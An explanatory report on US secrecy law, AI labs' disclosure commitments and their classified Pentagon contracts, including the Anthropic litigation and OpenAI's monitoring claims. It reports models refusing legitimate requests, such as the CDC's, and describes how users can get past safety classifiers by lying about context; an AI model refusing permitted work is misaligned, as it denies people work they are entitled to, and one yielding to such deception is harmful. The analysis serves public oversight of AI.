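# Classified work by AI labs and their commitments to transparency and outside scrutiny

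## What do secrecy rules require, and what have AI labs promised to disclose?

Classified work by AI labs is work that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do for a government under its secrecy rules. It is mostly running language models on military or intelligence networks, but it can also include testing or training a model with secret information. The same companies have publicly promised to be open. They publish accounts of the dangers their models pose, ask outsiders to check those accounts, and give staff ways to raise an alarm. A company cannot keep these promises about facts the law forbids it to reveal. How much the public loses depends on the details of the law and the promises, since secrecy law leaves a good part of a lab's work unrestricted and the promises have their own exceptions. This section covers American rules because the largest known classified deployments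 are in the United States.

### How a fact becomes classified

US presidents have set the rules on classification by executive order since 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), a guide by the research arm of Congress. The current rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama signed. Under the order an official may classify a piece of information only if four conditions hold:

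1. The official has "original classification authority", the power to declare something secret for the first time.
2. The US government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. It falls into one of eight categories, among them military plans, intelligence methods, weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.
4. The official judges that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

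The expected harm sets the level: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

For an AI lab, the second condition matters most. A company that tests its own commercial model for its own purposes owns the results, and officials ordinarily cannot classify them just because they are alarming. If the company runs the same test under contract for an agency, the results are produced for the government, and an official can classify them. Nuclear weapons data are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act protects them separately, and the government has long held that this protection applies no matter who produces the data.

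No lab employee has original classification authority. An employee who produces something that seems to need protection must handle it as classified and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. In practice, though, most classification is derivative, meaning that anyone who summarises or extracts classified material must carry its markings over to the new document. An engineer who writes up a model failure from classified logs will usually produce a classified write-up, without any official making a new decision. Facts that are individually unclassified can also become classified in combination if together they reveal something new. DoD's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security*, a training sheet for Pentagon staff, gives the same warning.

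On paper, the limits on classification are strict. Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, save an agency from embarrassment or restrain competition. If they significantly doubt that something needs to be classified, they must leave it unclassified. They must also set a date when the classification ends, which is ten years away by default and in most cases no more than 25.

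Enforcement is weaker, since the rule on doubt creates no right that a court will review. Only "authorized holders", people who already have lawful access, can challenge a classification from within. Their appeals go to an interagency panel that also hears the public's requests for declassification. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives unit that oversees the classification system, reports in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting there in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline. A lab that thinks an agency has wrongly classified a safety finding can have its cleared staff object, but a decision may take a long time.

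### Who may see it

To read a classified document, a person must pass a background check to get a clearance, sign a nondisclosure agreement, and have a need to know. Companies need their own clearance. Under the federal rules for contractors, an agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor a company, which cannot apply on its own. The government then examines the company's foreign ownership and clears its key managers.

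The need-to-know requirement may be a bigger barrier to a lab's safety staff than clearances are. The order defines need to know as a finding within the executive branch that someone requires specific information to perform or assist in a lawful governmental function. Checking a model against the company's own voluntary safety policy may not count as such a function unless the contract makes it one. A safety researcher with a Top Secret clearance may therefore have no right to read a Secret report on a model they helped test.

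A few senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense, can create a special access programme for the most sensitive matters. This is a compartmented programme with its own access list. They may create one only where the threat to specific information is exceptional and ordinary clearance rules are not enough. Even at the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the overseer, an agency head may restrict access to the director and one other employee, or to the director alone.

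Secrecy rules also cover the use of AI systems. In a notice of 30 March 2026, ISOO (2026) told agencies that staff may not enter classified information into an AI system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such material. A lab that wants classified customers has to put its model on a network that meets those terms.

The Pentagon has also planned to let companies train models on classified data, according to a March 2026 news report, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The Pentagon would still own the data, and lab staff would need clearances to access it. A model trained on secrets may repeat them, so officials could have grounds to classify transcripts of its safety tests too.

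### The nondisclosure agreement and the penalties

Most people with access to classified information sign Standard Form 312, a contract between the individual and the US government. Its obligations last for life unless the government releases the signer in writing, even if the signer resigns, loses their clearance or the contract that gave the lab the information ends. Signers who are unsure whether something is classified must ask before they disclose it. People with access to compartmented intelligence sign another agreement that requires them to submit manuscripts on related subjects for prepublication review. The order's procedure for challenging a classification does not cover those manuscripts.

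Courts have enforced such contracts. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits of a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had skipped the review, although the agency conceded that the book contained nothing classified. In 2020 the Justice Department won a judgment of about $5.2 million against Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents on US surveillance, over a book and speeches that he had not submitted. A lab employee bound by the same kind of agreement could lose in court for publishing an essay on military AI without review, even if it contained nothing classified.

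Criminal law is patchier, with no single statute that punishes every disclosure of classified information (Congressional Research Service, *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*, 2017). The main statute, the Espionage Act of 1917, protects information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is marked classified, and prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind. Unlawfully keeping or passing on such information can bring up to ten years in prison, as can publishing secrets about codes and communications intelligence. Government personnel who knowingly take classified material to an unauthorised place risk up to five years. Passing secrets to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or, in some cases, death. One contractor received 63 months for giving classified material to the news site The Intercept. An agency can also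 revoke someone's clearance without a prosecution, and the person often loses their job as a result.

### Three other kinds of secrecy

Labs and agencies also withhold unclassified information. A trade secret is commercial information, such as a training method, that is valuable because competitors lack it. Stealing one is a federal crime, but a lab may publish its own trade secrets whenever it likes. Confidentiality can also come from a contract clause between two parties. Breaking the clause leads to a lawsuit or a lost customer, and the parties can agree to waive it.

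Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), the order that set up the CUI programme, expressly excludes classified material. ISOO (2026) issued new guidance on CUI in September 2026. Contractors' duties to protect CUI come mostly from their contracts. Disclosing CUI is not in itself a crime, but some of the laws that require its protection, such as export controls, carry criminal penalties.

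These differences matter whenever a lab cites national security to explain a gap in a safety report. The lab has no choice about withholding information marked Secret, but it agreed to any confidentiality clause and could have bargained over the terms.

### What the labs have promised

Most of the promises are in safety frameworks, in which a lab describes the severe risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The frameworks began as voluntary, but California's SB 53 has since turned parts of them into legal duties for large developers, including reporting critical safety incidents to the state.

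Anthropic's promises are unusually detailed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, the safeguards around them and whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic also promises to "disclose the existence of each redaction made in the public version" and aims to give brief reasons. But one permitted reason, "legal compliance", covers export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties, so a reader who sees only that label cannot tell whether the redaction protects a government secret or follows from a contract clause Anthropic negotiated.

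It is also unclear whether Risk Reports cover a model that only a classified customer uses. The reports cover publicly deployed models and certain models used inside the company, and such a model fits neither description well.

Anthropic must obtain outside review of a report that is significantly redacted and covers a model past the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It must also do so when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, asks for it. In other cases, the company will "work toward" outside review. Reviewers see far more than the public does, and they may say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. They do not see what the law prohibits Anthropic from sharing, so an ordinary reviewer can judge whether a trade secret should have been redacted but cannot judge this for a classified finding.

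At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report. The policy's term "regular-clearance" staff refers to people with Anthropic's standard internal access, not a government clearance. A report with classified content could not lawfully go to 200 people unless each of them met the access conditions. More likely, the report would omit classified findings from the start, so there would be no redaction to disclose.

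Anthropic's staff may also report breaches of the policy anonymously and have a choice of recipients. The company promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone from raising safety concerns. If a reported breach is confirmed and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will notify its board and "may" notify the public.

OpenAI's commitment is broader and looser. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company commits to explaining how it will "show externally that the safeguards are sufficient". It planned to publish its safety reports with each model launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document on its legal duties and wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation". A promise to publish reports at launch does not clearly cover a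 model's later installation on a classified network.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 makes a narrower promise. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share information with appropriate government authorities. Secrecy rules obstruct this promise the least because officials can hold clearances, but the public would also learn the least from it.

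Some commitments have weakened. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced it with company plans and industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic will not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful set the pace. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon". The person who led the rewrite took significant responsibility for it in the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and argued that some old requirements had been distorting the company's safety efforts. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to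 keep commitments it would not follow.

Disclosure commitments, by contrast, expanded. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, and in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) gave its trust the power to approve outside reviewers. Because the policy now promises less restraint, it relies more on publication, so each exception to publication weakens it more than it would have weakened the old policy.

OpenAI narrowed its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible, but says the framework is not "much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance.

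| What labs promise or owe | Secrecy rule it meets |
|---|---|
| Publishing risk findings and system cards | Derivative classification: text that draws on classified material keeps its marking until the government lifts it |
| Review by outside experts | Each reviewer needs a clearance, a signed agreement and a need to know |
| Reporting incidents to a state or the public | Recipients must meet the same access conditions |
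| Internal channels for concerns | Need to know and compartmented access lists apply between colleagues |
| Freedom of staff to speak publicly about safety | Standard Form 312 for life, prepublication review for some, and the Espionage Act |
| Telling government authorities about severe risks | Need to know applies to officials too |

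## What has become public about the labs' classified contracts?

The US government has volunteered little about its classified AI contracts. Most of what outsiders know comes from a lawsuit by Anthropic, a blog post by OpenAI, a leak about Google, and records that journalists obtained by suing the Pentagon. As a result, Anthropic's relationship with the government, which broke down, is the best documented, and much less is public about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

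### The July 2025 agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build prototype AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Official announcements at the time gave few details. The tools the Pentagon now runs on classified networks are based on those prototypes.

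Intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through partner companies' platforms. The Pentagon also granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The main record of these arrangements is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's later lawsuit.

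The usage policy for this military work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

### Anthropic's refusal

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. The Intercept describes the failed deal as one for classified networks, so the talks may have covered both GenAI.mil and those networks.

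Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the Pentagon's AI contracts.

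On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalised on 3 March.

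Part of the Pentagon's justification is directly relevant to whether a lab can scrutinise classified uses of its own model. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. Michael later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. The court record does not show whether the executive's concern was legal, ethical or about Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. After this episode, a lab might reasonably fear that officials will treat questions about a classified operation as disloyalty.

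### Two courts reach opposite results

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in the litigation, explains this split in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

The first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the company did not meet the statute's definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for public criticism. As evidence, she cited an email about a possible contract that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, in which he wrote, "I think we are very close here."

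Challenges under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that this statute does not require bad intent. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), it noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin had found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Both findings can be true, because a company can, before delivery, train a model to refuse certain tasks and still have no control over it afterwards.

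Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The case was about limits on what a model does, and it is less clear that the same reasoning would apply to a lab that demanded, for example, the right to publish safety findings. But the ruling weakens any lab's negotiating position, because the Pentagon can now threaten more than the loss of one contract.

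The September decision did not overturn the August one, which rests on the other statute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its petition, the company argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

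### The companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". The day after signing, OpenAI quoted some of the contract in a post, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

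Google followed in April. The public learned of its deal from a leak and a report by the news site The Information, and hundreds of staff then signed a letter of protest. A Google DeepMind researcher said management never clearly told employees that it was negotiating the contract or had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

The reported terms allow the Pentagon to use Google's technology for "any lawful purpose". They include wording that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but lawyers who studied this wording concluded that it does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful government use. He saw no such duty in OpenAI's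 contract, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of it and that other clauses might undermine the company's assurances.

xAI accepted similar terms, as did Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies would provide AI on its networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Impact levels are the Pentagon's grades for how sensitive the information on a cloud system may be. Levels 4 and 5, for which Claude won approval in June 2025, cover controlled unclassified information. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret, and officials generally use Level 7 to mean Top Secret systems. The announcement therefore gave the public a list of suppliers and a rough idea of how secret their work could be, but not the terms that govern it.

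### What the Pentagon released under the Freedom of Information Act

The fullest set of contract documents became public in September 2026, after The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. FOIA lets anyone request US federal records, but exempts classified material and confidential business information, among other things. The Pentagon handed over more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, on the July 2025 agreements and their later amendments.

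The papers describe a much closer relationship than a software sale. Under all four agreements, the companies could receive sensitive material such as test datasets and briefings on military missions and threats. In return, they would brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where AI is heading, comment on its AI strategy, and take part in simulated crises. Google would also report on how US adversaries use AI.

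The labs also agreed to supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of the dangers that their next models might bring, which the Pentagon wanted "to avoid strategic surprise". The labs promise the public something similar in their safety frameworks, but they must give these forecasts to the Pentagon under contract, and officials could classify them because the work is produced for the government.

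Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the labs have so far given little evidence for their forecasts, and that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products. Relying on the forecasts alone would be a serious problem, but the Pentagon also does some checking of its own. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests.

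Later amendments added items to the Pentagon's purchases, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A company that wanted to be more open could waive the confidentiality claim.

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February is the only released contract that covers a classified deployment. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. It also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight terms, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements.

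### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The release also led to an argument over what OpenAI had signed. Under an amendment numbered P00003, the Pentagon bought, among other things, the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models". The amendment defined these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A model "refuses" when it declines a request, usually because its developer trained it to treat such requests as dangerous. OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document on 6 February 2026 that records OpenAI's agreement to P00003.

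The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that its reporters had asked only for final, executed contracts and that none of the papers they received was marked as a draft. When they asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon whether the clause was in the final agreement, the lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, without giving a date.

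OpenAI said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the executed contract did not include it. The company also said it "never agreed" to such language. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase does not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. The Pentagon's denial is narrower, because it would still be true if OpenAI had signed the clause on 6 February and the amendment of 27 February had then replaced it.

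OpenAI's own account confirms that the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI accepted. The 6 February signature would settle this only if the released text is the one OpenAI signed, and the government's lawyer first said that it was, then that it was not. The lawyer's first answer and the lack of a draft marking are evidence against OpenAI's account. But agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and OpenAI would be taking a considerable risk by lying about a document that the lawsuit may still make public. The Intercept discloses that it is also suing OpenAI over copyright, though that has no bearing on what the papers contain.

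Even the correct version of P00003 might not show how OpenAI's military models behave. A contract can include a request for few refusals that is worded differently, and the government completely redacted a section on "Mission Models" under the same heading in the 27 February amendment.

A low refusal rate would not prove that OpenAI had removed its safeguards. Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards", but any useful military model must answer some questions that a public one declines. ChatGPT will not help rank targets for drone strikes, for example. Even the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had legitimate requests refused in 2025 because it was using the commercial version of Claude. No released document shows which requests a military model still refuses, though that matters more than the refusal rate.

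### What OpenAI published and what it left out

In a post of 28 February, OpenAI set out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems. The contract language it quoted sets narrower limits. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The weapons clause applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the clause on high-stakes decisions covers only those that already need human approval. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, these limits would seem to loosen too. OpenAI says that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's rules even if they change, but the clauses it quoted do not clearly do this.

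After criticism, OpenAI published two more clauses on 2 March. Under them, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and the ban also covers deliberate tracking with commercially purchased data. This addition matters because US agencies can lawfully buy large amounts of personal data.

Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, points out that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could still leave a large gap in the deal's limits on surveillance. The government usually describes the data on Americans in its bulk purchases as incidental. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of those users were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" surveillance. The government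 has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already holds, and such searching is the kind of work a language model would do.

For several of its other assurances, OpenAI has published no contract text at all.

| What OpenAI says | Contract text it has published | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | A ban on intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | Whether searching data the government already holds counts |
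| No use by intelligence agencies such as the NSA | None | Whether other military units may run tasks for them |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | A ban where law or policy requires human control | Whether a change of policy would lift the ban |
| OpenAI controls its safety stack (the filters, monitoring and other safeguards around the model) | None | Whether the Pentagon can demand changes |
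| Cleared OpenAI staff are "in the loop" | None, though the FOIA papers provide for embedded engineers | Whether those staff can see or stop a particular use |
| OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms | None | How OpenAI would establish a breach |

The redacted "System Oversight" section may contain answers to some of these questions, though some of its text may be properly classified. But OpenAI published clauses from the same agreement within a day of signing it, and added more two days later with the Pentagon's cooperation, so not every term is secret just because the work is classified. Google and xAI could presumably seek permission to do the same.

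By early December 2026, there appeared to be no reports that the Pentagon had released either the corrected OpenAI document or the other companies' classified-network agreements.

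## Can a lab see what its model does on a classified network?

A lab cannot report failures it does not see, and what it can see depends mostly on its access to the logs, the stored records of users' prompts and the model's outputs. Anthropic has told two courts that it cannot see how the military uses its models, and in the California case the government offered no evidence to the contrary. OpenAI says it can monitor its classified deployment, but it has published too little for outsiders to check that claim.

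### An ordinary commercial service

When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude at home, the prompt goes over the internet to a data centre that the lab runs or rents. The model replies from there, and the lab's safeguards can check the prompt and the reply on the way. The lab usually keeps the logs for a limited period, although some business customers use a cloud company that keeps them instead. Authorised staff can read conversations that the safeguards flag. If they find a new kind of misuse, they can update the filters the same day without asking the customer and discuss it with colleagues within the limits of privacy and company confidentiality.

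The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and has users agree to a usage policy. Only the real-time safeguards let Anthropic see what users are doing, and the company can't see this on military networks.

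### A model handed over to the military

Anthropic supplies Claude Gov to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. A copy of the model runs inside the military's own systems, and the prompts and replies stay there. Anthropic cannot read the prompts. A limited monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The company therefore has no technical way to enforce its usage policy, which binds the Pentagon only by contract.

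Anthropic also cannot patch a deployed model like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in a sworn declaration that any update needs the approval of both the government and its cloud provider, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company later told the appeals court in Washington that it has no "kill switch".

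There is little reason to doubt Anthropic's account. The company had a motive to stress how little it can see or do, because the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage its models, but the government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access.

Anthropic learns most of what it knows about this use from its customers. The Pentagon sends it feedback and requests, and agencies complain when a model refuses legitimate work. This gives the company a skewed picture, because customers have much more reason to report a refusal than to report that the model helped with something the usage policy prohibits.

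Anthropic may have sought more notice than this. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a court declaration that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic would then have learned about some of the most sensitive uses before they happened. The Pentagon treated the idea as a demand for the power to approve military operations.

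### A classified cloud with the lab's own safeguards

OpenAI describes a closer relationship, in which its models run only in the cloud, behind safety systems that the company operates, and OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. If the system works as described, a military user's prompt goes to a data centre approved for classified information. There, OpenAI's automated classifiers scan the exchange for signs of prohibited use.

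If the logs contain classified text, they have to stay in a classified environment, and OpenAI's ordinary monitoring team could not lawfully receive them in an ordinary office. OpenAI has not said who holds the logs or which of its staff may open them.

A lab can send improvements into a classified network more easily than it can get evidence out. OpenAI can build a better classifier in its normal offices and send it in, probably after an approval step like the one Ramasamy described. But if a classified prompt defeated the old classifier, that prompt cannot leave the network, so the engineers who write the fix may have to work without seeing it.

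| | Commercial service | OpenAI's classified cloud | Claude Gov on a military network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs | The lab or a cloud company | Not public, but classified logs must stay in a classified environment | The Pentagon or its contractors |
| Who may read them | Authorised lab staff, within privacy terms | People with a clearance and a need to know; OpenAI has not said which of its staff qualify | Cleared government or contractor staff, but not Anthropic |
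| Who can update safeguards | The lab | OpenAI, by its own account | Anthropic can supply a new model, but the government and cloud provider must approve it |
| What staff may tell uncleared colleagues | Most things, within privacy and confidentiality rules | Unclassified facts only | Unclassified facts only |

### What cleared employees can see and pass on

The need-to-know rule also applies to logs, so a cleared engineer who helps one command with logistics may have no access to an intelligence unit's prompts. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked seven companies with classified-network agreements, including Google, xAI and Microsoft, what their cleared staff can see of the queries, data and outputs in an environment "governed by strict compartmentalization" (Warren, 2026). She also asked whether safety researchers must be involved before a use begins or may learn of it only afterwards,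 and whether the company can stop a use that crosses one of its limits. OpenAI was not one of the seven, but its phrase "in the loop" leaves the same questions open.

Even an employee who sees a problem can say little about it outside the classified network. The nondisclosure agreement prohibits them from describing a classified prompt or output to an uncleared colleague, including the chief executive. They may pass on unclassified facts. For example, if a model mishandles long tables, an engineer might be able to reproduce the fault with unclassified data and report that version to the team that trains the model. Many safety problems are harder to describe without revealing classified details. Saying that a filter missed a request to track a certain group could reveal whom the military is watching.

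So a few people with clearances may know of a failure while the rest of the lab, including the staff who write its public safety reports, does not. Cleared employees are still a useful safeguard, since they can object on the spot or help correct a fault within the classified system.

### Can OpenAI "independently verify" its limits?

In its February post, OpenAI wrote that its deployment "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". It attributed this ability to cloud-only deployment, including classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates, and listed researchers with security clearances as a further protection.

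A lab may be unable to see how its model is used even when the model runs in the cloud. Claude Gov also runs with cloud providers, and Anthropic sees none of its prompts. OpenAI also argues for the cloud on the grounds that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, which the contract does not cover. This limit does rule out some weapons, but a model in a data centre could still pick targets and send them to a weapon over a network.

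The classifiers are a more serious safeguard, but their weakness is that they process text without its context. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this argument in an internal memo that leaked in March 2026, which The Decoder described in *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The text alone doesn't show whether a human will review the model's answer, whether the people in a dataset are American, or how the government obtained the data. A user can often get round a refusal by lying about any of these. Amodei guessed that such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military settings.

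The percentages come from a rival and are not based on any published measurement, and Amodei apologised after the memo leaked (Fortune, 2026). His technical point still holds. A classifier would probably catch a request to follow named Americans. But if an analyst uploaded a file of phone locations and said the phones belonged to foreign fighters, the classifier could not check where the file came from. It therefore works better against careless or open misuse than against users who hide their purpose or sincerely believe it is lawful.

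Cleared researchers could supply some of the missing context by asking users what they are doing, but they would need access to each operation, and the Pentagon decides who gets it. The main difficulty with the word "independently" is that OpenAI would depend on the Pentagon for the access it needs to check the Pentagon's conduct.

The post also described a system that OpenAI had not finished negotiating. On 4 March Connie LaRossa, who leads the company's US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The technical mechanisms and the specific uses were supposed to be settled during a three-month implementation period.

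If OpenAI's arrangement works as the company says, it should reveal more than Anthropic's and may catch some violations. The published evidence does not show that OpenAI can verify compliance with its limits. To show this, OpenAI would need to demonstrate that its staff can read a representative share of the logs, trace where the data came from, and find out what users did with the model's answers.

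### The Google employees' letter

In a letter on 27 April 2026, Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. L'Orient Today's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* reported more than 600 signers, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. The employees wrote that refusal was "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with serious harm. Otherwise, they warned, harmful uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

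The employees were arguing about both visibility and control. Google's usual monitoring cannot connect to a model on an air-gapped network. The organisers added that Google could not enforce the contract wording it had proposed, because Pentagon policy prohibits outsiders from imposing controls on the Pentagon's AI systems. If the policy is as broad as they said, OpenAI would seem to need an exception to have "full discretion" over its safeguards.

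Google signed its agreement at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Management later told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military. Google replied publicly, in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, that providing access to its commercial models through an API, "including on Google infrastructure", is a responsible way to support national security. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a hosted model.

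Only the mention of Google's own infrastructure is relevant to what the company can see. If Google runs some of the servers, its cleared staff may see more than the letter assumed. But a company can maintain a server without permission to read what passes through it, and Google did not say it would monitor prompts. Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer who signed the letter, said management had mainly responded by encouraging staff to trust leaders to sign good contracts.

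Anthropic's court evidence supports the employees' account of what a lab may be unable to see, though it concerns a model other than Google's. Their conclusion that Google should refuse classified work depends on how much assurance a lab should require. Refusal guarantees that Google's models play no part in classified operations, which no monitoring system could do. It does not prevent the operations, since the Pentagon has other suppliers. Someone who would accept less than a guarantee could ask for read-only access to logs. Google's contract gives it no right to veto lawful military decisions, but reading logs does not require a veto.

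### Amodei's statement on the Minab strike

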